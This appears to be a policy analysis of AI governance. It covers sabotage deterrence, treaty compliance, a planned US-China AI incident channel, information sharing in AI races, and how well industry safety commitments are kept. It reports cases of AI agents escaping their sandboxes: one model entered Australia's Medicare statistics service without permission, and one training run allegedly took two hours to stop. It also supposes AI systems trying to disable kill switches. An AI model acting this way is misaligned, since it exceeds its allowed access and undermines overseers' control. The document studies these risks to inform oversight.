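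A surprise attack would be a more immediate problem. If each side can always destroy the other's data centres after losing its own, striking first gains nothing, because both fall from 10 units to 1. But if one side can disable the other's switch, it can attack and keep its 10 units while its rival falls to 1. A rival that suspects this may strike before its switch is disabled. The switches would have to survive an attack and resist hacking, including by AI systems that might try to prevent their use. Nobody has built such a switch for a hostile government. The authors estimate only a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like Plan A happens.

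### Does sabotage replace an agreement?

MAIM in its minimal form needs no treaty, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect that states would sabotage dangerous projects even without one. But they describe its tools as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, because a wary government would not accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage might also persuade a reluctant state to negotiate.

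The threat of punishment works much better with an agreement than without one, because it influences a state only if the state can escape the punishment by complying. Without agreed terms, a government that halts a project cannot be sure that its rivals will notice, refrain from attacking, or stop their own work. An agreement sets out what the government must do and what it will get in return. It also gives other states a lawful reason to inspect, which breaks the circle that MIRI identified.

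An agreement can also set the red line earlier. MIRI would place it at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, well before AI automates its own development. Rivals could detect a violation sooner and would have more time for sanctions before anyone considered a missile strike. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes this approach, with export controls, sanctions and visa bans before any disruption of a project. However, such a line would also block many harmless uses of AI.

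Sabotage therefore makes sense as a last resort for enforcing an agreement, but it is a poor substitute for one. Governments will probably prepare for it anyway, so diplomats may first have to agree on what the two sides will not sabotage.

### High compliance and shallow promises

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that a treaty nobody breaks is not necessarily a success. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can easily keep a shallow agreement because it requires little of them, but a deeper one needs stronger enforcement because it makes cheating more profitable.

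The deterrence condition gives the same result. If a party gains *d* by cheating on a promise of depth *d*, and the others can make it lose at most 5, they can enforce the promise only if *d* is less than 5*p*/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of catching a cheater | Deepest promise that a loss of 5 can enforce |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 79% | 18.8 |

Governments that understand their own limits will sign only what they can enforce. An observer would therefore see perfect compliance in all three rows, although the last promise is nine times as deep as the first. Judging an AI commitment requires asking what the parties would have done without it. For example, a developer that already tests its models before release will have an excellent record of keeping a promise to do so.

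The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had defended the opposing, "managerial" view in *On Compliance* (1993). They held that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to make the required changes. Their remedy was to clarify the rules, settle disputes and help the party that is struggling. They considered sanctions costly and rarely useful.

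The history of oil pollution at sea gives some support to both sides. Early treaties limited how much oil tankers could discharge, and crews broke the limits at night, when nobody was watching. In the 1970s governments instead required large new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive, yet the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* (1994) that almost every owner complied. A better-designed rule made the difference, as the managerial school would expect. But enforcement had improved too, because inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain one that didn't.

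Some AI violations will fit the managerial account. OpenAI's alleged failure to stop a training run for two hours after an agent escaped looks like incapacity, since the company had nothing to gain from the escape. A deadline for fixing the alarm system and help from engineers who have solved the problem elsewhere would do more good than a fine. Parties will also disagree in good faith about definitions, especially in a ban on research that makes general AI "significantly" more capable.

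A limit on frontier training is different, because it would require parties to change their behaviour a great deal and they could gain enormously by breaking it. If they planned only for honest mistakes, they would give a deliberate cheater time. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. A six-year delay would be far too long in AI, so an agreement could give a party 30 days to explain a suspected breach or correct it without penalty, provided it suspends the disputed work on the first day.

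## Sharing information about incidents and dangers

A deadline for explaining a breach helps only if someone has noticed the breach. When an AI agent escapes its developer's control, the developer may be the only one who knows, and a country whose computers the agent enters may think it is under attack. An incident channel is meant to warn that country before it draws that conclusion.

The designers of a channel have to decide what counts as an incident, who must report one at home, and what triggers a warning abroad. They also have to decide who staffs the channel, what the sender may withhold, and what the receiver may do with the information. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel in September 2026, but have not publicly answered any of these questions.

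### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On September 20, at talks in Manhattan, Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. Beijing had long wanted to reopen the issue of chip export controls, but the Americans kept it out of the talks. China's public account of the meeting did not mention the proposal.

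China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said they took place within the existing trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side, according to the Chinese state broadcaster (央视新闻's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

By September 26 the U.S. and Chinese governments had both published an agreement between their presidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two texts.

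| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". Beijing did not use it. The difference would matter if one side later argued that the term covers only the most advanced models. Bessent had proposed limiting the channel to national security events, but neither passage does so or sets any other threshold.

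On November 10 Bessent said the U.S. and Chinese governments would each be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taken literally, that leaves out incidents involving a French model, or a published model that criminals run on rented servers. An intrusion by either would be just as easy to mistake for an attack by the other government.

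Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump, who had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Neither leader specified how the incident channel would work.

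It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The presidents discussed AI, which might satisfy the American text. A separate session of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published before that date, but no public account confirms that the session happened. By early December, neither government had announced whether the channel was operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

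### What counts as an incident

A useful definition of an incident relies on facts that people can establish within hours, such as "an AI agent entered a system its operator had no permission to use." "A loss of control" would be a poor definition because engineers may argue for weeks about whether an agent disobeyed its instructions or followed bad ones.

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that there are two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. Reporting an attack by criminals is much easier for a government than reporting an accident, because it means asking for help against a common enemy rather than admitting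 a failure by one of its own companies. The US and Chinese governments may therefore find it easier to start with attacks, though a rival has less chance of learning the truth about an accident without being told.

### Who must report at home

A government can't warn another about an incident that its own companies have concealed from it. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

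An intrusion in Australia shows how long a warning can take without an effective rule. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI has reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The company knew of the access in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

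The government therefore learned of the intrusion 72 to 101 days after it happened, depending on the day in June. One to three months passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 days before it told Australia. A reporting deadline would shorten only the second period. To shorten the first, developers would have to monitor their agents better, or the owners of the affected systems would have to notice the intrusion themselves.

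Existing deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of such an incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, so an agent that quietly enters a statistics portal may fall outside it. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give ordinary network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities. Those rules were not written for runaway agents either. But if both countries kept their present deadlines, the Chinese government might often learn of an accident in China well before the US government learned of one in America, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt an American promise of prompt notice.

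### What triggers a warning abroad

Developers should report a broader range of incidents to their own government than that government reports to other states. A government needs reports of small incidents to see patterns, but a rival that received all of them would have trouble picking out the urgent ones and learn a good deal about the sender's industry.

Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies both ideas and Bessent's original proposal to four hypothetical incidents.

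| What another country's AI does | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | National security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters a closed statistics portal without reading personal records | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Shuts down a hospital's computers | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Tries and fails to enter a nuclear command network | No | No | Yes |
| Causes a stock-market crash through lawful trades | No | Yes | Possibly |

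A duty to report only incidents that cause harm would miss a failed attempt on a nuclear command network, which is the incident most likely to start a war, while a duty to report all unauthorized access would cover many trivial cases. Drafters could instead require notice of any serious harm and of any attempt, successful or not, against a short list of systems such as nuclear command, power grids and hospitals. Each side could describe those systems by type, because listing their addresses would help an attacker find them.

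The sender also shouldn't have to confirm the cause of an incident before warning others. If it had to, the warning would arrive after the receiver had decided how to respond. An early message could report only that an agent has left its permitted environment, that the sender is trying to stop it, and that another report will follow in six hours.

### Who staffs the channel

Bessent and He, who lead the AI talks, are close to their respective presidents, but a treasury secretary and a vice premier can't monitor for incidents around the clock. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, either in the institutions that already work on AI safety or in new regulatory bodies. These staff would need the authority to send a first alert before ministers agree on the wording, and a direct way to reach senior officials. Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly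 reach the leaders of both countries.

Basing the dialogue in the trade consultations is also risky, because a tariff dispute that ends those meetings may end the AI talks too. Disputes have made existing channels between China and the United States unusable before. China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, including talks on maritime safety, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

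The military talks have since resumed. The two militaries held a working group on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, and maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026). The maritime talks include an annual review of how both sides have followed agreed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. An AI channel could have a similar review, in which staff go through the year's alerts and work out why any were late. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

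### What the sender may withhold

If China finds Chinese AI agents inside an American power company, it can call Washington and say the intrusion was an accident, but an attacker would say the same. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A small calculation shows what the message is worth. Suppose American officials have found the intrusion and think there is a 40 percent chance that it is deliberate. A government with a real accident on its hands would report it 90 percent of the time, and an attacker would send a false report half the time. After a report arrives, the chance of an attack is

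0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 27 percent.

That is lower, but still high enough to frighten people. Now suppose the report must include evidence that an attacker could or would provide only 10 percent of the time, such as the agent's original instructions and a way to shut it down. The chance of an attack then falls to 7 percent. If no report comes, the chance rises to 77 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second. Silence is therefore more alarming when a channel exists, so a government that opens one and then neglects it may be worse off than if it had never opened one.

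A report that an intrusion was accidental is also more convincing if it arrives before the receiver has found the intrusion, since few attackers would announce an attack nobody had noticed. If the Medicare intrusion had involved an American model and a Chinese ministry, a warning in June would have been good evidence of an accident, but by September it would have looked like damage control.

The sender will want to hold back anything that exposes its models or its intelligence sources. A warning can usually leave out the model's weights, training methods and test scores, but it should include the time of the incident, the affected addresses, the digital traces that defenders should look for, and whether the agent is still active. According to EconoTimes, Chan thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information of this kind. Whether to share the agent's instructions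 is a harder decision, because they help to show that the intrusion was an accident but may also reveal what the company was working on.

### What the receiver may do with a warning

Whoever receives a warning will need to tell hospitals, network operators and others who can protect themselves. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, marking messages with one of four colours to show how widely recipients may share them, from only named individuals to the general public. Governments could adopt this protocol unchanged.

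A state or developer that warns others about an incident will want a promise that the warning won't lead to sanctions, a lawsuit or a press conference. It will also worry about helping attackers, because describing how an agent escaped from common security software also shows how to attack everyone still using that software. If the incident can wait, the sender can reduce this danger by giving the software's maker a few days to fix the flaw before describing it abroad, but a warning about an agent already loose in foreign networks can't wait.

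A promise about how shared information will be used is almost impossible to check, since a government can say it found a flaw by itself. Triolo expected the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The practical way to protect it is to send very little.

### The hotline of 1963

People often compare the planned channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", a pair of teleprinter links. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 and opened the line on August 30. They chose written messages because speech is easy to misunderstand, particularly through an interpreter. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour.

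During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war. Soviet forces could see the planes for themselves, so he revealed no secrets by explaining why they were there.

The 1963 memorandum between the United States and the Soviet Union set out the hotline's equipment, route and staffing, but did not require either country to report anything. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Washington and Beijing have tried to start with incident reporting, which is the harder part. They promised a channel for incidents without agreeing what counts as one,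 and they haven't described the equipment or the operators either.

The hotline also connected the two people who controlled the weapons. In AI, companies have the facts, and a president using the line may know less than an engineer in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Unlike the hotline, an AI channel therefore depends on companies reporting to their own governments.

### Channels between companies

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats such as attempts to break into a developer's systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

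This specifies what to share better than the two governments have, and the Forum gives the companies a permanent staff to run the exchange. But its public summary sets no deadline, so a member can wait months to share anything and still comply. The Forum also did not include Musk's xAI, the Chinese developers, or those who most needed warning in 2026, Hugging Face and the Australian government. An industry channel helps developers fix shared weaknesses, but developers should also have a separate duty to directly notify the owner of any system their agent has entered.

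The collaboration among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that Chris Lehane confirmed in September is less clear. Lehane compared it to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. The companies have published no terms, so outsiders can't tell whether they exchange incident reports, run tests together or mostly hold meetings. The collaboration may add little to what the Forum's agreement already allowed.

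Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing information than to a joint slowdown, but companies still want legal certainty. Kitson reports that a defence bill is said to include a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff for a limited antitrust exemption covering data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. As described, the list omits accidental escapes by a developer's own agents, which were the main problem of 2026 and could be added in a few words.

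### When information makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how more information can increase the danger even without leaks.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

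With two teams, the equilibrium safety levels, none of which can exceed 1, are:

- μ/(2*e*) if neither team knows any capability, including its own;
- *c*/(1 + *e*) for a team that knows only its own capability, *c*;
- Δ/*e* for the leader if both capabilities are public and it leads by Δ.

The third formula comes from the follower's choice. To win, the follower must cut its safety to just under *s* − Δ, and the value it expects from winning is then the same amount. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It will cut corners unless *s* − Δ is no larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without the follower cutting corners is Δ/*e*, which is very low when the lead is small.

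Averaging over the possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, and Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that information increases the danger. But real developers know roughly how good their own models are, so the relevant change is from the fourth column to the fifth, which can increase or reduce the danger.

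When capabilities can vary widely between teams, a strong team that knows only its own capability assumes it is probably well ahead and takes care. If it learns that a rival is close behind, it takes fewer precautions. When the range is narrow, a team always has to fear a close rival, so learning that it has a clear lead lets it take more care. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, finds the same two effects, with rivals competing harder when they learn that they are evenly matched and less when they learn that they are far apart. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

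On that reasoning, it would be unwise to tell the US and Chinese governments exactly how close their countries are in AI, because the gap appears to be small. But both governments already have a fair idea from public benchmarks, so one more disclosure may do little harm.

### Why other models favour openness

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms can sustain pacing only if each sees soon enough what the other is doing. The conclusions differ because the two models describe different situations.

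In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses its safety level once. A team that learns its rival's position can only use that knowledge to adjust its own risk, because neither team has a later round in which to reward restraint or punish cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose again at every moment, so a firm with information about its rival's conduct can hold back on the condition that its rival does too. The prize also matters, since the smallest lead wins everything in the first model, while a slightly better product earns slightly more profit in the second.

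Secrecy about capabilities is safer when rivals are closely matched, have no agreement and expect the race to have one decisive finish. Openness about conduct is safer when they will keep dealing with each other and can respond to what the others do. A joint commitment is meant to move the parties from the first situation to the second, but they remain in the first until it has some force. A drafter should therefore arrange a way to check conduct before inviting the parties to compare their best models.

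### Danger, position and methods

A single incident report can contain very different kinds of information. A developer might write, "Our new model, trained in half the usual time by method X, scored 90 percent on our research test and then escaped through a flaw in its sandbox." The flaw is information about danger, the score reveals the developer's position in the race, and the training details describe a method.

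Information about danger usually helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms that learned the hazard was 0.7 instead of 0.3 would start to gain from pacing together, but they would stop pacing if they learned the opposite. Parties who ask for honest evidence have to accept that risk, because they would soon stop trusting a channel that carried only alarming news.

*Information about position* calls for more care. Some agreements need it, since a leader that has promised to wait for its rival to catch up must know when the rival has. An evaluator whom both sides trust could report only whether the gap is larger or smaller than an agreed size. This would still reveal something to both parties, but much less than a full set of scores.

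*Information about methods* covers ways to make AI safer and ways to make it more capable. Sharing safety methods makes it easier to be careful, but sharing capability methods can help a follower catch up. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader in the model above accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. If a shared method halves its lead, the chance rises to 80 percent. Many methods serve both purposes. For example, a tool that shows engineers why a model fails also helps them improve it. In those cases the parties could share the result, such as a working patch, and keep the technique secret.

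The imaginary report would still be a useful warning without the score and method X. The developer's staff should remove both before sending it, following a standard form, because people in a hurry tend to send either everything or nothing.

### Why parties hide incidents

Officials hide accidents to avoid blame. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within months, governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They acted quickly partly because Chernobyl had shown that such accidents are hard to hide. An AI agent releases no radiation for other countries to detect, so they depend on whatever traces it leaves in the systems it enters.

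Companies also fear lawsuits, and with reason, since California's case against OpenAI relies on the Hugging Face breach. They worry that a report will show rivals how the company's models work or where its security is weak.

A developer weighs these losses against the chance of being found out. Suppose it would lose 6 units by reporting an incident. If it stays silent, there is a 30 percent chance that someone else will reveal the incident, in which case it would lose 15. Its average loss from silence is 4.5, so it keeps quiet. It would report if legal protection cut the loss from reporting to 3, if a penalty for concealment raised the loss from exposure above 20, or if victims became good enough at spotting intrusions to raise the chance of exposure above 40 percent.

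Aviation has a tested way to protect people who report safety problems. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and removed their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the scheme because pilots were unwilling to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences.

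A reporting system for AI incidents could similarly send reports to a body with no power to fine the developer, and bar plaintiffs from using a promptly filed report as evidence. Developers should remain liable for the harm itself, so a hospital that lost its computers could still sue using its own logs. If reporting also removed that liability, developers would have less reason to prevent the next incident.

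Governments could add a clause under which a warning is not an admission of responsibility and the receiver won't impose sanctions because of it. An American president could promise this for his own administration, but couldn't bind Congress or a state attorney general. Beijing would have fewer legal obstacles, but local officials may hide bad news from their superiors, as some did in Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A warning system between governments can't fix that, although a rule that protects the first person to report might help.

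## Judging the commitments already made

Developers and governments have already made several promises about AI. Anyone who wants to build on them can quickly test how much each is worth by asking five questions taken from the steps of drafting.

1. Is the promised act specific? Two people who disagree about AI should be able to agree on whether the party has done it.
2. Is it more than the party would do anyway? A perfect record may only show that the promise was shallow.
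3. Can others check it?
4. Does a breach cost the party anything?
5. Does the promise cover those who matter for its purpose?

Good answers to four questions don't make up for a bad answer to the fifth. For example, a company's promise to publish its chief executive's name would be specific and anyone could check it, but it would change nothing.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

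- attack their own models to find dangers, and let outsiders do so (red-teaming);
- share information about risks;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- reward people who report flaws;
- mark audio and images made by AI;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society;
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any model already released, including GPT-4. A company that signed in July therefore promised nothing about models less powerful than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

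In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

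The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did best on marking AI-made content, at 92 percent, but many got those points because they made no audio or image models. Excluding that promise lowers the overall average to about 47 percent. Red-teaming, the promise closest to the dangers that most worry the developers, averaged 35 percent.

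Protection of model weights scored lowest. The paper gives two averages for it, 17 percent in the summary and 23 percent in the results, and both are poor. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because the summary lists it among the companies with no points while the detailed table gives it full marks.

A low score is only weak evidence that a company broke its promises. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and just one of the eight promises was about publishing. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get no points for it. Some points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time.

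The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but it may have done so anyway because this is good advertising. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the AI companies' commitments. The companies had said they would follow them until regulation covered the same issues. The White House never set up a way to monitor compliance.

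### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments are more demanding. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gave companies until the February 2025 summit in France to publish a safety framework explaining how they would handle severe risks. It also commits them, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. This is not a deep promise, because the companies choose the thresholds themselves.

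Four more companies later joined the original 16, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found frameworks from 12 companies and named six that had published none. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies without one, including all three Chinese signatories. The difference must be IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul but appear in neither of Stelling and colleagues' lists.

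At least 30 percent of the signatories failed to publish a document they had promised by a fixed date. The text they signed has no penalty for this.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8. A framework that combined the best provisions from the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

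These low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They read only the frameworks, so a careful company with a thin document scores badly. A company could also earn points for having a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that nothing would cross it. The Emirati company G42 came third, and SaferAI had helped write its framework.

The scores on particular points are more useful than the totals. The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds. Yet all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often relied on words such as "severe" that outsiders cannot measure. The median score on measures against loss of control was 6 percent.

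Some promises also weakened. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with its competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, although the Seoul text requires companies to publicly explain changes to their approach.

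Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model with unacceptable risks, which makes no exception for a company in a close race.

Standards that depend on what competitors do can weaken without anyone openly breaking a promise. Suppose two companies take turns revising their frameworks, and each time the one revising allows itself 10 percent more risk than the other. After seven revisions, the accepted risk has nearly doubled.

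California's frontier AI law now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Even if a violation had a 79 percent chance of being detected, and a company that was caught also lost what it had gained, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than about $3.8 million to the company.

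Violations are also hard for outsiders to find. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had promised such reviews, but Anthropic limited its own to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company had held every required meeting without assessing whether its safeguards worked.

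### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
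2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. The Accord is voluntary and had no dates until December 3, when officials met the companies to discuss how to carry it out. CNA (2026) reports the dates the White House announced. The last column of the table lists proposed criteria for fulfilment.

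| Step | Date | What should count as fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | Written standards that are the same for all six, including a time limit for stopping an agent that leaves its permitted environment |
| Internal team | Form it by December 31, 2026 | A named head who can halt a training run and report directly to the board committee |
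| External auditor | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | A published name and scope, access to logs and unreleased models, and freedom to publish findings |
| Board committee | "Aim" to review compliance by January 31, 2027 | A review of the auditor's first findings, and a public list of problems with deadlines for fixing them |

A company could meet every deadline and achieve very little. "Minimum internal standards" may mean that each company writes its own, as happened after Seoul. The standards and the board review are due on the same day, so a committee could be reviewing compliance with standards adopted that day. A company could also wait until December 31 to hire an auditor, and then for only a week's work. Even an auditor who used the full month available after that date would have time to read the procedures but perhaps not to test them.

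An auditor could test the controls by secretly instructing an agent to try to leave its sandbox, then timing how long the company takes to stop it. California alleges that OpenAI took two hours in September. If the six companies published their times every few months, outsiders could see whether the Accord was making a difference.

The Accord seems to go further than most signatories' earlier promises. Of the six signatories, only OpenAI clearly gave a board committee oversight of AI safety in the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic scored 25 percent on that point and the other four scored 10 percent or less. On internal audit, none of the six scored above 25 percent, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero. Some may have had such arrangements without writing them into their frameworks. Two weeks before signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to admit embedded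 evaluators, so the external layer probably adds least for them.

The independence of outside evaluation is the most doubtful part of these commitments. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The Accord, as The Western Journal quotes it, calls the auditor independent but does not specify who chooses it, who can dismiss it or who may read its findings.

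The signatories include most of the leading American developers, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed commitments in 2023. No Chinese developer takes part. These gaps matter less than they would in an agreement to slow down, because a company that submits to an audit loses little competitive advantage to one that doesn't. For the same reason, the Accord can't replace a limit on the pace of development.

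The Accord contains no penalties, but a company that falsely claims to have kept its promises could face legal trouble. American consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive claims, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies that broke voluntary privacy promises. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. The vaguer a promise is, the harder it is to prove a claim of compliance false. The government could also make the Accord binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering this, and the Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps".

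### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

The understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions has no written text, only Bessent's account of it. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the White House did not answer a request for comment.

The leaders could agree on a text when they wanted one. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence was easy to repeat because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on almost the same one in 1985, while a sentence on military AI would have needed new definitions.

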